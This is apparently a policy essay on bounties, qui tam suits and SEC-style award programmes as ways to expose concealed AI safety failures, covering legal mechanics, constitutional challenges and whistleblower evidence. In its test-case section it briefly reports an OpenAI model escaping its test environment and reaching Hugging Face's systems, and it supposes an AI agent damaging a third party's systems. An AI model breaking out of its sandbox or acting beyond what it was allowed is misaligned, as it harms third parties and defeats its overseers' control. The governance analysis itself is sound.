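# Bounties and private enforcement as ways to reveal hidden AI safety failures

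## The case for paying people to expose AI safety failures

In private enforcement, private people enforce a public law by suing offenders or reporting them for money, either instead of a government agency or alongside one. The earliest example in the Congressional Research Service's *Qui Tam* (2013), a survey for the US Congress, dates from 695, when King Wihtred of Kent decreed that anyone who informed on a freeman for working on the Sabbath should get half the fine. Americans today can earn similar payments by exposing fraud against the government or violations of securities law.

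Some researchers want to extend bounties to artificial intelligence (AI). A bounty is money promised to whoever reports or proves a violation or a defect. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, propose an office that would take tips about violations of AI regulation and pay for those that lead to sanctions. Grunewald (2025), in *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls*, supports a Senate bill that would reward people who report breaches of export law, including the smuggling of AI chips. Using bounties to expose hidden safety failures is harder than using them to expose smuggling. These failures are dangerous capabilities, incidents and broken safety commitments that the public and regulators do not know about.

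### What a developer knows that a regulator does not

A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, usually learns what a model can do before anyone else. Its staff test the model and may use it inside the company to write code or run experiments, either before releasing it or without ever releasing it. Kwon and Casper (2026) note in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that these internal versions often have weaker safeguards. Some are "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request and which developers keep for research.

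After a company releases a model, users complain, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and rivals study it. A model used only inside the company produces no such signals, so officials cannot reliably tell which internal models exist, what they can do, or whether staff follow the company's announced safety protocols.

State law only partly closes this gap. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both from 2025, call on large developers to send regulators quarterly confidential summaries of the risks from internal use and to report serious incidents. But the developer writes the summary and keeps the underlying test data, and Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in either statute for checking the summary against the data. They also examined a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would let officials request a company's code, training data and model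 weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but officials would have to know which company to ask. On their reading, a company could run a highly capable system internally for years, and only a whistleblower or an eventual release would reveal it.

One response is to ask developers to disclose more. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists what companies should reveal about the capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance of their internal models. This would help if a developer is careless or unsure what to publish. If management wants to hide something, someone else has to reveal it, and employees are the obvious candidates. The *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026), from AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, rates employees as "significantly better able to detect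 risks than hypothetical regulators", because few people outside the companies understand the technology or the culture.

### Public and private enforcement

*Private Enforcement versus Public Enforcement* (Franck, 2019) describes the familiar arrangement of public enforcement. An agency investigates suspicious activity by requesting information, interviewing people and inspecting firms. If it finds a breach, it goes to court, orders the firm to stop or imposes a fine.

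Private enforcement begins when a legislature decides to rely on private people for some enforcement. *Private Enforcement of Statutory and Administrative Law in the United States* (Burbank, Farhang and Kritzer, 2011) suggests that "privately-initiated enforcement" might be a better name, since the government can take over a case that a private person started. The paper lists seven advantages that advocates claim. The most important for concealed failures is that people close to a violation collectively know far more than an agency could learn by monitoring, even on an optimistic budget. Private enforcers can also keep up the pressure when an agency is short of money or reluctant to confront the industry it oversees. The paper cautions that most of this literature is advocacy for one side or the other. With poor incentives, private enforcement can produce much less than a well-funded agency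 would.

### Four kinds of bounty

In a qui tam suit, a private person, called the relator, sues on the government's behalf and keeps a share of what the suit recovers. The main American law allowing such suits is the False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the government and lets the government take over the relator's case.

An award programme leaves enforcement to an agency, which investigates tips and pays tipsters a share of the penalty. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays between 10 and 30 percent of the money it collects when original information leads to more than $1 million in sanctions, according to its online notice *Whistleblower Actions During Government Shutdown*. Some newer schemes cap the award instead. *Trump and Vance to announce a $25M whistleblower program* (Superville, 2026) describes one that offers at most $30,000 for a tip about fraud in federal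 programmes.

A bug bounty is a reward, usually paid by the company, for finding and privately reporting a flaw in its product. OpenAI (2026), for instance, invites reports of hostile text that can hijack a user's AI agent at least half the time. The company's own teams sort the reports. Its public safety programme excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do things it would normally refuse, but OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns on some of them.

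The fine-insured bounty exists only as a proposal. In *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes letting competing bounty hunters prove offences in court, punishing nearly all offences with fines, and requiring everyone to carry enough insurance to cover their fines. In the simplest version, the fine goes directly to whoever proved the offence. An anonymous forum post, *Fine-Insured Bounties as AI Deterrent*, applies the idea to anyone who advances AI at all, though its author calls it a "hare-brained scheme".

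Anti-retaliation protection, which often comes up in the same debates, bans employers from punishing employees who report but does not itself pay them for reporting. Twenty House Democrats sought this general kind of protection in October 2026, when they asked OpenAI's chief executive to protect the company's whistleblowers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). Protection can also cover reports that a penalty-funded bounty would not reward. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before Congress, would cover employees who warn of a serious danger even when their employer has broken no law. In those cases, an award programme would have no penalty to share with them.

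The other tool is the ordinary lawsuit, in which an injured person claims compensation for a loss. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a model bill that would let people sue frontier developers without having to prove carelessness. These claimants would still need to have been injured, whereas a relator can sue over a danger that has not yet hurt anyone.

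### Four test cases

Whether a bounty could work depends on what sort of failure it is supposed to expose. Four hypothetical cases mark out the range.

- Case (a), the unreported accident: an AI agent, a model that acts on computer systems by itself, damages a third party's systems, and the developer stays silent.
- Case (b), the withheld result: an internal test shows that a model has a dangerous capability, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, and the developer does not publish the result.
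- Case (c), the skipped test: a developer's safety framework, its published account of how it tests for severe risks and what it will do about them, promises a test that the developer never runs.
- Case (d), the undiscovered capability: a model can do something dangerous, and nobody has found out.

The accident in case (a) has a close precedent. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The public knows about that incident, whereas in case (a) the developer keeps quiet and the victim, who may have logs of the intrusion, cannot tell where it came from.

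A June 2026 bill would address case (b) by requiring frontier developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

In cases (a) to (c) the developer is concealing something. At least one person inside the company knows the fact, or holds the records that would establish it, and a bounty would have to persuade that person to talk. In case (d) the developer has no secret to reveal, so a bounty would have to pay for a search. The likely recipient is a skilled tester with access to the model, who need not be an employee.

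A company's own bug bounty therefore fits case (d) but does little for the other three, since management already knows what happened and decides what the programme pays for. Qui tam suits and award programmes fit those concealed cases better, but do little in case (d) unless the law penalises a developer for failing to look.

### The argument in six premises

The case for bounties can then be put as an argument with six premises:

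1. Someone other than the developer's management knows of the failure or can find it.
2. The failure breaks a legal duty that carries a penalty.
3. The reward outweighs the cost of reporting.
4. Payment brings true reports that would not otherwise come.
5. Agencies, courts or companies can screen out false reports at a bearable cost.
6. Regulators alone would find less.

If all six hold for a given kind of failure, adding bounties should reveal more of those failures. They may well hold for one test case but not another.

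Premises 2 and 3 are both true or both false more often than it first appears. Qui tam suits and award programmes pay out of the penalty, so a person who reports a failure that breaks no law earns nothing, however dangerous the failure is. This is a problem in case (c), because a safety framework is the company's own document, and skipping a test that it promises is an offence only if a law makes the promise binding. A bug bounty doesn't need premise 2, because the company pays on its own terms, but it covers only what the company chose to include.

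Besides legal fees, the losses in premise 3 can include a reporting employee's job, shares in the company and the goodwill of future employers. The employee would collect a reward only if the case succeeds, perhaps years later. The reward has to be large enough to make up for these losses, the delay and the chance of getting nothing.

Premise 4 concerns what the money adds. An engineer who would have gone to a regulator anyway out of conscience may collect a large award without the public learning anything extra. Payment might even discourage some people from reporting. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites work by the legal scholar Orly Lobel on this point: when people already consider breaking the rules unethical, rewards "may be unnecessary, or, worse yet, counterproductive".

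Screening (premise 5) may be harder for AI than for fraud. An invoice for goods that never arrived is clearly false, whereas competent researchers can disagree about whether a test result shows a dangerous capability. Whether premise 6 holds depends on the regulator. An office that reads quarterly summaries would miss a lot that employees know, but inspectors with permanent access to the company, like those the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at nuclear plants, would miss less.

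### What supporters and sceptics expect

Supporters expect the money to reach people who know that something is wrong but have kept quiet. Beri and Baker think that whistleblower programmes could be a "force multiplier" for AI regulation, because reports from insiders make it possible to enforce rules that nobody could otherwise check. Supporters also expect a deterrent effect, since managers have less reason to hide an accident if they think somebody will report it. Grunewald adds that penalties can pay for both the awards and the staff who handle the tips. In the wider debate, according to Engstrom's *Agencies as Litigation Gatekeepers* (2013), supporters of private enforcement value it as a check on agencies that have come under the influence of the firms they regulate.

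Engstrom reports that critics find private enforcers overzealous, uncoordinated and democratically unaccountable. Such complaints are old. The Congressional Research Service describes English informers who dug up forgotten statutes and threatened to sue unless their targets paid them. More recently, the Progressive Policy Institute (2025), a Washington think tank, objects to "vigilante actions", suits in which for-profit lawyers rather than public prosecutors enforce AI law, and holds that state officials already have the tools they need. Sceptics may also fear that employees will exaggerate problems, or report them to the government before telling the colleagues who could fix them. Grunewald, a supporter, concedes that large rewards could tempt people to do both, but thinks that sworn statements and bans on people who submit frivolous tips can contain the problem.

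Supporters and sceptics of bounties can both accept that employees know more than officials do. Bloomberg Tax's *AI Whistleblowers Can't Carry the Burden of Regulating Industry* calls whistleblowers an integral part of the safety system but rejects the idea that they can do a regulator's job. Sceptics of this kind would rather put the effort into inspectors with a right of entry. Supporters answer that inspectors also need someone to tell them where to look.

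## How whistleblower lawsuits and award programmes work

Qui tam suits and award programmes both start with a private person giving evidence to the government in confidence. In a qui tam suit, that person, called the relator, can pursue the case in court even if the government declines to join. But a whistleblower who reports to the SEC gets no award unless the SEC decides to act.

### A False Claims Act suit

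The False Claims Act, which Congress passed in 1863, makes anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money liable to the government. Relators, the private parties who sue on the government's behalf, need a lawyer but need not have suffered any harm themselves, according to the Department of Justice's undated memo *False Claims Act Cases*.

The relator files the complaint under seal, which keeps it from the public and the defendant, and gives the Justice Department substantially all of their evidence. Under the U.S. Code, the seal lasts at least 60 days, and a judge can extend it if the government shows good cause. Each extension is usually six months. According to a memo by officials in one district, most cases there that the government joined or settled had stayed sealed for at least two years.

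The law requires the department to investigate during this period. Officials can subpoena documents, interview witnesses, compel testimony and consult experts. An employee of an AI company who knows that a worrying test took place but has no copy of the results would need that help.

When a complaint concerns a safety failure, a long seal keeps the details of a dangerous capability from people who might misuse them, but the public may hear nothing for years while the company carries on using the model. Prosecutors can ask the judge for permission to show the complaint to others, which might include an AI regulator.

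The department then decides whether to intervene, which means taking over some or all of the case. According to the memo, it intervenes in fewer than 25 percent of suits, but that figure is old, since the memo still gives the penalty as $5,500 to $11,000 per claim. If the department declines, the relator may continue alone, but the suit usually ends when officials tell the relator that they intend to decline.

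### From the government's loss to the relator's payment

A defendant who loses the case owes three times what the government lost, though a court can reduce this to double in some circumstances. The defendant also owes a penalty for each false claim, currently between $14,308 and $28,619, according to *Adjustments to penalties for violations occurring after November 2, 2015* in the eCFR, the government's online copy of federal regulations.

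Suppose a contractor sends a federal agency 100 false invoices and receives $2 million it did not earn. Tripling the loss gives $6 million. The minimum penalties on the 100 invoices add $1,430,800, so the contractor owes $7,430,800.

If the government intervened, the relator gets 15 to 25 percent, or between $1,114,620 and $1,857,700, depending on how much they contributed to the case. If the government declined and the relator won alone, the share is 25 to 30 percent, or between $1,857,700 and $2,229,240. The defendant also pays the relator's reasonable legal fees. A court can reduce the share of a relator who planned the fraud, and a relator convicted of a crime for their role in it gets nothing.

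These sums apply to a complete victory. If the contractor settles for $4 million after the government intervenes, the relator gets between $600,000 and $1 million.

The formula produces large rewards because it multiplies a financial loss, so without a loss most of the money disappears. In that case, the penalties for 100 false invoices would still total at least $1,430,800, but for a single false claim a relator could receive at most 30 percent of $28,619, or less than $9,000. A new AI safety law that copied this formula would therefore pay very little for exposing a danger that had not yet cost the government anything, and would need large fixed penalties instead.

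### Rival claimants and old news

Under the first-to-file rule, once a relator has sued over a fraud, only the government can bring a related suit based on the same facts. This rewards filing quickly, because if five engineers know about the same false claim and one files first, the other four may get nothing. The rule applies only while the first suit is pending, so if a court dismisses that suit on procedural grounds, another relator can file a new one.

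The public disclosure bar stops people from collecting money for allegations that are already public. Unless the government objects, a court must dismiss a qui tam suit if substantially the same allegations have already appeared in the news media, in a federal report, audit or investigation, or in a federal hearing to which the government was a party. State reports are not on the list, so an incident report that a developer filed only with California would not trigger the bar by itself.

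The law makes an exception for an "original source". A relator qualifies by voluntarily giving the government the information before it becomes public, or by having independent knowledge that materially adds to the public account and giving it to the government before suing. An engineer who in March tells the Justice Department about a concealed accident therefore keeps the right to sue if a newspaper reports it in April, but may lose that right if they tell only the newspaper.

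The exception also matters to outsiders. Data miners, who base qui tam suits on analysis of public data, have brought more than 45 percent of complaints since fiscal year 2024, according to LexBlog.

### An SEC award

The SEC's programme, which Congress created in 2010, covers violations of securities law. Tipsters don't have to work for the company they report, but they must be individuals rather than organisations. They submit a form under penalty of perjury. According to the SEC's *Whistleblower Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), they can report a violation that has already happened, is under way or is about to happen. But a relator under the False Claims Act has to wait until somebody has made a false claim.

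SEC staff examine each tip and pass the promising ones to investigators. A tip has a better chance if it names the people involved, cites particular transactions or points to non-public documents. The tipster may wait a long time without news, because the agency investigates confidentially and generally won't confirm that a case exists.

A tip can earn an award only if it contributes to a successful case, either by prompting a new investigation or by adding significantly to an existing one. An employee's report to the company can also count if the company passes the information to the SEC and the employee does the same within 120 days of reporting internally.

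When a case produces sanctions above $1 million, the SEC posts a notice on its website, and anyone who thinks their tip helped has 90 days to apply for an award. The agency may contact a tipster as a courtesy, but tipsters are responsible for meeting the deadline. Staff may wait until all appeals have ended before assessing a claim.

If the SEC wins an order for $20 million and collects $15 million, the award is between $1.5 million and $4.5 million, because the 10 to 30 percent share applies to the money collected. If several people contributed, they divide the award. If the order had been for $900,000, nobody would receive anything, however useful the tip was.

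Under the U.S. Code, the SEC chooses the percentage at its discretion, considering how important the information was, how much the tipster helped and how far an award would deter other violations. A tipster can appeal against a refusal to pay but not against the size of an award within the permitted range. The SEC has narrowed its discretion over smaller awards with rules that presume a 30 percent share for awards of $5 million or less, which would make the award in the example $4.5 million. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, proposed a similar presumption in June 2026, according to Cohen Milstein's *CFTC Proposes Amendments to Whistleblower Award Determinations* (2026).

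Anonymous tipsters must have a lawyer submit their information to the SEC and certify it. They have to identify themselves to the SEC before it pays them. The agency must otherwise keep their identity confidential, although it may have to produce documents in court that reveal it.

### Who can qualify for an SEC award

A tip must contain "original information", which the SEC does not already have and which does not come solely from news reports or official proceedings. The SEC rule, *Other definitions* in the eCFR, allows this information to come from the tipster's independent knowledge or independent analysis. Independent knowledge means facts that the tipster did not get from public sources, such as what an employee saw at work. Independent analysis means the tipster's own examination of information, which may be entirely public, as long as it reveals something not generally known.

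Outsiders can qualify for an SEC award through analysis, but they have to use public material to show something that is not apparent from simply reading it. Sending the SEC a company's published accounts with a note that they look suspicious isn't enough. A comparable rule for AI could reward a researcher who compared a developer's public statements with the behaviour of its released model and worked out that the company could not have run a test it had promised.

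The rule also excludes some people who are likely to know a lot. Compliance and internal audit staff generally cannot claim an award using what they learn in those jobs, and directors and officers generally cannot claim one using what they hear about misconduct from someone else or through the company's procedures for handling it. The exclusion ends 120 days after they report the matter to a supervisor or another responsible person in the company. They can also qualify sooner if they reasonably believe that going to the SEC is necessary to prevent substantial financial injury to the company or its investors, or that the company is obstructing an investigation.

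Copying these exclusions into an AI programme could do damage in the case of the skipped test. The person most likely to notice is an employee who checks whether the company follows its safety framework, and a lawyer could well classify that job as compliance. The employee might then have to wait four months while colleagues used the untested model. The exception for financial injury would not obviously help if the danger was to the public. A legislature could avoid the problem by letting safety staff report immediately when they reasonably believe people are at risk.

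### Who controls the case

| | Qui tam suit, government intervenes | Qui tam suit, government declines | SEC award programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the case | Relator | Relator | SEC |
| Who runs it | Justice Department, with the relator still a party | Relator | SEC |
| Who decides the payment | Court, within 15–25% | Court, within 25–30% | SEC, within 10–30% |
| What happens if officials lose interest | They can settle or seek dismissal | Relator can continue | No case and no award |

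The government and the court both limit a relator's control over the lawsuit. Once the government intervenes, it has primary responsibility for the case and can settle over the relator's objections if the court finds the terms fair. It can also ask the court to limit how many witnesses the relator calls. If it declines to intervene, it can still demand copies of the court papers and join later for good cause. A relator who wants to drop the suit needs written consent from both the court and the Attorney General.

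The government can also end a suit that the relator wants to continue. In *Polansky* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the government must first intervene, which it can do late in the case if it shows good cause. Judges should then grant its request to dismiss in "all but the most exceptional cases".

For hidden AI failures, the main advantage of qui tam over an award programme is the relator's right to continue the lawsuit without the government. An agency might ignore a good tip because it lacks technical staff or because the administration does not want to confront a developer. A relator can proceed despite this inaction, but a government determined to protect the company can intervene to have the case dismissed.

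### The constitutional dispute

The same independence has exposed qui tam to constitutional attack. In 2019 Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor, sued her employer and related companies. She alleged that they had sent false diagnosis codes to Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, to obtain higher payments. The government declined to take over. In 2024, after years of litigation, the defendants argued that her suit violated Article II of the Constitution, which deals with the presidency, in three ways:

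- Under the Appointments Clause, the President appoints officers of the United States, and nobody had appointed Zafirov.
- The Take Care Clause makes the President responsible for seeing that officials carry out the law, and the defendants said he had too little control over relators to do so.
- The Vesting Clause gives executive power to the President, so Congress could not hand part of it to a private litigant.

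A federal district court in Florida accepted the argument about appointments and dismissed the case. It relied on a Supreme Court test under which an officer is someone who exercises significant authority and occupies a continuing position. The judge reasoned that relators had significant authority because they could enforce federal law in court, much as special prosecutors do. The judge also found that they held a continuing "office of relator", which existed whether or not anyone filled it.

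On 1 September 2026 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, threw out that ruling. Its only ground, according to the opinion in Law.co's *Clarissa Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC* (2026), was that a relator does not hold a continuing position. A relator's role ends with the case, brings in money only if the case succeeds and cannot pass to another relator. The judges compared relators to a surgeon whom the government paid per examination to check pension applicants. The Supreme Court had decided in 1879 that the surgeon was not an officer. The judges distinguished relators from independent counsels, who received public pay and whose replacements continued the same investigation. They also noted that no law mentions an "office of relator".

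This reasoning should also apply to an AI statute, since none of it depends on fraud or lost money. A law that gave selected private enforcers a salary and a permanent role would be more vulnerable.

The judges did not decide the larger question of whether the President has enough control over relators, though control had dominated the oral argument, according to Akerman's *Control Was the Question, Continuity Was the Answer*. They sent the arguments about the Take Care and Vesting Clauses back to the district court, which could strike down the qui tam provisions again, this time on those grounds. Earlier courts generally rejected the Take Care argument because they thought the government kept sufficient control, according to the Congressional Research Service. The government's broad power to dismiss these lawsuits, which the Supreme Court recognised in *Polansky*, should strengthen that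 reasoning.

But three Supreme Court justices have doubts about whether qui tam is constitutional. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in *Polansky* that it had long inhabited "something of a constitutional twilight zone". Justices Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett agreed that the Court should consider the question in a suitable case, according to the law firm Seyfarth. The Court needs four votes to take a case, according to Goodwin's *Eleventh Circuit’s Zafirov Decision Leaves Key Constitutional Questions Open* (2026). Other challenges are pending in the Third and Fifth Circuits, according to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*.

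According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the *Zafirov* defendants had until 16 October 2026 to ask the Eleventh Circuit for a rehearing and until 30 November to petition the Supreme Court. It is unclear whether they filed either request. Barnes & Thornburg's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions Against Appointments Clause Challenge* describes Supreme Court review as less likely because the appeals courts agree with one another and part of the case is still unresolved.

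### Standing when the government has lost no money

A separate constitutional rule, called standing, normally requires a plaintiff in federal court to have suffered a concrete injury, but relators often have not suffered one.

The Supreme Court dealt with this problem in *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000), in which a former employee accused a state agency of making false claims for federal environmental money. The Court held that the hope of a reward is not an injury, just as a bet on the outcome of a lawsuit is not. But the alleged fraud had injured the government, and the False Claims Act in effect assigns part of the government's claim to the relator, who can then sue on it much as someone who buys a debt can sue the debtor.

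Suppose Congress fines developers for concealing dangerous test results and lets anyone sue for a share of the fine. In the case of the withheld result about biological weapons, the government has bought nothing from the company and lost no money, so the injury it could assign to the person suing is less obvious.

Both sides could cite the *Stevens* opinion. The Court identified two injuries to the United States: the money lost through fraud, and the injury to its sovereignty when someone breaks its laws. Concealing the test result would cause the sovereign injury, and supporters of the statute could argue that this is enough. They could add that the first Congress passed laws allowing informers to sue for penalties, and that the Court relied on this history. A developer would reply that the Court described the relator as receiving part of a *damages* claim, and that Congress cannot assign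 a general interest in seeing people obey the law.

The closest modern precedent favours the supporters. Federal law used to let anyone sue a company for putting false patent markings on its products and keep half the fine. In *Stauffer v. Brooks Brothers* (2010), a case about bow ties marked with expired patents, the Federal Circuit held that breaking this law injured the United States even without a financial loss. It also held that a private person could sue as the government's assignee. But the decision binds few other courts, and in 2011 Congress abolished the public's right to bring such suits. According to the Congressional Research Service, the only federal laws that still allow qui tam suits are the False Claims Act and laws protecting American Indians.

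A federal AI statute with a qui tam provision would therefore be defensible but risky. Its drafters could make it more likely to survive a court challenge by stating that concealment injures the United States, expressly assigning the relator a share of the penalty claim, and giving the government the same power to intervene and dismiss as under the False Claims Act. An award programme avoids the standing problem because the agency sues in its own name and the tipster is not a party.

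Federal standing rules do not bind state courts, so California or New York could let private people sue there over breaches of state AI law, if the state's own constitution allows it. Such suits may be open to constitutional challenge in some states. Two justices of the Texas Supreme Court have suggested that a future case should examine whether the qui tam provisions in Texas's false claims law are constitutional, according to Law360's *How 11th Circ.’s Zafirov Decision Could Upend Qui Tam Cases*.

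## What employees know and what stops them reporting it

Premise 1 is that someone other than management knows of the failure or can find it. This holds for most corporate wrongdoing because employees see it happen, but whether they report it is much less certain. With AI, sometimes the staff have not noticed the failure either, which happens less often with fraud.

### Who exposed corporate fraud

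Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, tried to identify who first exposed each large American corporate fraud between 1996 and 2004. They started with shareholder lawsuits against US companies with more than $750 million in assets. They dropped suits that judges had dismissed, those that settled for less than $3 million and some others that looked weak, which left 216 cases. These are alleged frauds, because most of the companies settled without admitting wrongdoing.

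For each case, the researchers searched about 800 news articles to find who first exposed the scandal. This was not always the person the press had celebrated. For example, they credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal with exposing Enron, rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee reporters usually call the Enron whistleblower.

In about 30 percent of cases the company itself revealed the fraud, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. Employees exposed 17 percent of the other 152 frauds, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5 percent, the media and industry regulators 13 percent each, auditors about 10 percent and the SEC 7 percent.

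Employees' 17 percent is more than twice the SEC's share, which is impressive because nobody pays employees to look for fraud. But it is low if, as Dyck and colleagues think, few or no frauds can happen without several employees knowing. In that case, employees knew about almost all of the 152 frauds and were the first to expose about one in six. The sample also leaves out every fraud that stayed secret, including those where all the employees who knew kept quiet. However, some of the scandals credited to journalists may have begun with an employee's secret tip, which the researchers could not detect.

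Inside knowledge mattered less in the biggest fraud cases. Across the whole sample, people with direct access to a company's information were 15 percentage points more likely to expose a fraud than people without it. This advantage disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to frauds with larger fines and settlements, and the share exposed by journalists, who will investigate a company for a long time if it is famous enough, rose to almost a quarter.

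### The health-care comparison

Money seems to persuade some employees to report fraud. Qui tam suits are more likely in US health care than in most industries, because the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 percent of the health-care frauds in the sample, compared with 14 percent in all other industries.

Dyck and colleagues tested several explanations for the health-care difference that have nothing to do with rewards. Frivolous suits made up a smaller share in health care than elsewhere, which counts against the idea that rewards mostly attracted opportunists. Employees in regulated industries in general were no more likely to expose fraud, which counts against the idea that health-care workers reported more because people in regulated industries are more alert to wrongdoing. Companies with fewer layers of management, where ordinary staff see more of what executives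 do, had more employee whistleblowers, but the health-care effect was about as large after allowing for this.

However, the comparison rests on few people, since the published percentages imply that employees exposed fewer than ten of the health-care frauds. Among employee whistleblowers in any industry whose names became public, 29 percent had sued for a reward in a qui tam suit. Three of these suits had already led to awards, of $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. The study is good evidence that large payments bring out fraud that would otherwise stay hidden, but it gives little basis for estimating how many extra reports a given sum would produce.

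In the same data, the researchers found no sign that legal protection without payment led more employees to report fraud. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 strengthened protection for employees who report fraud at public companies, the share of frauds that employees exposed fell from 18 to 13 percent. Auditors' share rose from 6 to 24 percent, so auditors may have exposed some frauds before employees could, and the researchers had only a couple of years of data from after the Act. They suggest that the right to keep a job is worth little if colleagues shun the employee, promotions stop or the scandal bankrupts the company.

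### What reporting costs

Of the employee whistleblowers whom Dyck and colleagues could name, 82 percent said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their responsibilities change significantly. Many others withheld their names. They made up 37 percent of employee whistleblowers according to the paper's detailed analysis, but 45 percent according to its introduction.

A larger study, *How Costly is Whistleblowing?* by Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos, is a little more reassuring. It examined up to 1,168 people who had filed suits under the False Claims Act. More than a third alleged that the company had fired them, and the company retaliated in all but 21 percent of cases. Employers typically ignored the original complaint, and only 6 percent opened an internal investigation. These figures come from the whistleblowers' own lawsuits, in which they had a strong incentive to portray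 their employers badly.

Many of them recovered over the following years. The researchers traced the careers of 89 whistleblowers through a professional networking site and found that the average person had a new job within about a year. The next job was at least as good as the old one for 52 percent, and 35 percent moved to a different industry. Whistleblowers' incomes were 7.3 to 8.6 percent lower than those of colleagues who had held similar positions, and this gap of $5,500 to $6,500 a year remained ten years after the lawsuit. The researchers estimated income from the median for each person's neighbourhood, so they would have missed a drop in earnings for anyone who stayed in the same house. Rank-and-file employees bore most of the loss, and middle and senior managers did not seem to suffer much.

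AI researchers might fare better or worse than these people. Their skills are in demand, which should make a new job easier to find. But there are only a few frontier developers, and Beri and Baker describe an industry in which most people know one another. A hospital administrator who reports false bills can move to another hospital, or at worst to another business, while a specialist in training very large models may find that the only comparable employers are three or four rivals with their own reasons to avoid hiring a known whistleblower. Someone who had to leave the industry would probably lose far more than 8 percent.

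The best evidence that such losses keep people quiet comes from workplace safety. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that employees filed more safety complaints with the regulator after sharp increases in unemployment benefits. Losing a job is one of the worst things that can happen to a person who reports, and more generous benefits reduce the financial loss. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so at least some of the additional complaints were valid. The effect was strongest at companies where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations.

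This study is closer to AI safety than the fraud studies are, because the employees were reporting dangers rather than false invoices. It also isolates the effect of compensating employees for lost income, which a bounty combines with a reward for reporting. Employees in the study earned nothing by reporting. They spoke up because unemployment benefits would make dismissal hurt less, and they would receive those benefits whether or not the regulator agreed with them. A bounty pays only after a successful case, perhaps years later. An AI programme that immediately replaced a dismissed employee's income might therefore bring in reports that even a large reward would not, at least from people who cannot afford to wait. Ordinary unemployment benefits would replace very little of a salary at a frontier developer, so the programme would have to pay much more.

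Fear of retaliation is one of several obstacles to reporting. Employees often don't know that a regulator's whistleblower programme exists, or doubt that officials will investigate what they send, according to *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025).

### Why some people report anyway

To learn what drives people to come forward, Beri and Baker picked 30 cases at random from lists of well-known whistleblowers compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that works with whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020, and a fifth involved safety violations.

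At least 90 percent of these people were insiders. Between 57 and 67 percent suffered retaliation, and four received death threats. Reporting damaged the careers of 43 to 57 percent, but 17 to 30 percent ended up with better careers. Beri and Baker give ranges because the records of some cases were incomplete.

At least 87 percent of the 30 whistleblowers appeared to have a moral motive, compared with 27 percent who had some financial motive. A third or more also bore a grudge. These figures are weak evidence of how well rewards work, because only four of the 30 used a reporting route that could have paid them. But moral motives are common even where money is available. Beri and Baker cite a study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers who had all filed qui tam suits and whose leading motives were integrity, justice and altruism.

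The sample contains only people whose reports succeeded and became famous, a serious bias that Beri and Baker acknowledge. They think this partly explains why just 13 percent sought anonymity, since unidentified whistleblowers seldom get onto lists. The bias may also exaggerate the role of conscience, if journalists and campaigners prefer to write about people with admirable motives. Most importantly, the sample has no cases in which everybody kept quiet, which are the cases a bounty is supposed to change.

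The obstacles these 30 people overcame are probably a better guide to everyone else. At least 43 percent of them feared retaliation, and at least 40 percent doubted that anyone would act on their report. Half first told someone inside their organisation, but at least 83 percent eventually went outside it. Employees who trust the company to listen may never need a bounty. Those who would need one have already tried to raise a concern internally or seen what happened to a colleague who did.

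### Equity and silence at AI companies

AI employees have often had strong financial reasons to say nothing. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked him to sign an agreement that barred him from criticising it. Former employees who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned. Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times that June that Kokotajlo refused, putting at risk nearly $2 million, most of what he owned. After the terms became public, OpenAI said it would not take back the equity, and it released most former employees from the agreement.

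Such an agreement works like a bounty in reverse. An employee who speaks loses a known sum immediately, whereas an award might never come. Kokotajlo's decision shows that some people will give up a very large sum to speak, but the public doesn't know how many of his colleagues signed.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six signed anonymously. According to The Verge Today, the signatories asked companies to give up non-disparagement clauses, set up a "verifiably" anonymous way to report problems, let staff raise concerns with the public and promise not to retaliate. They did not ask for rewards, but this is only weak evidence against bounties, because people who sign open letters are probably not the ones who most need paying. It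 does suggest that employees already willing to speak saw the penalties for speaking as the main problem.

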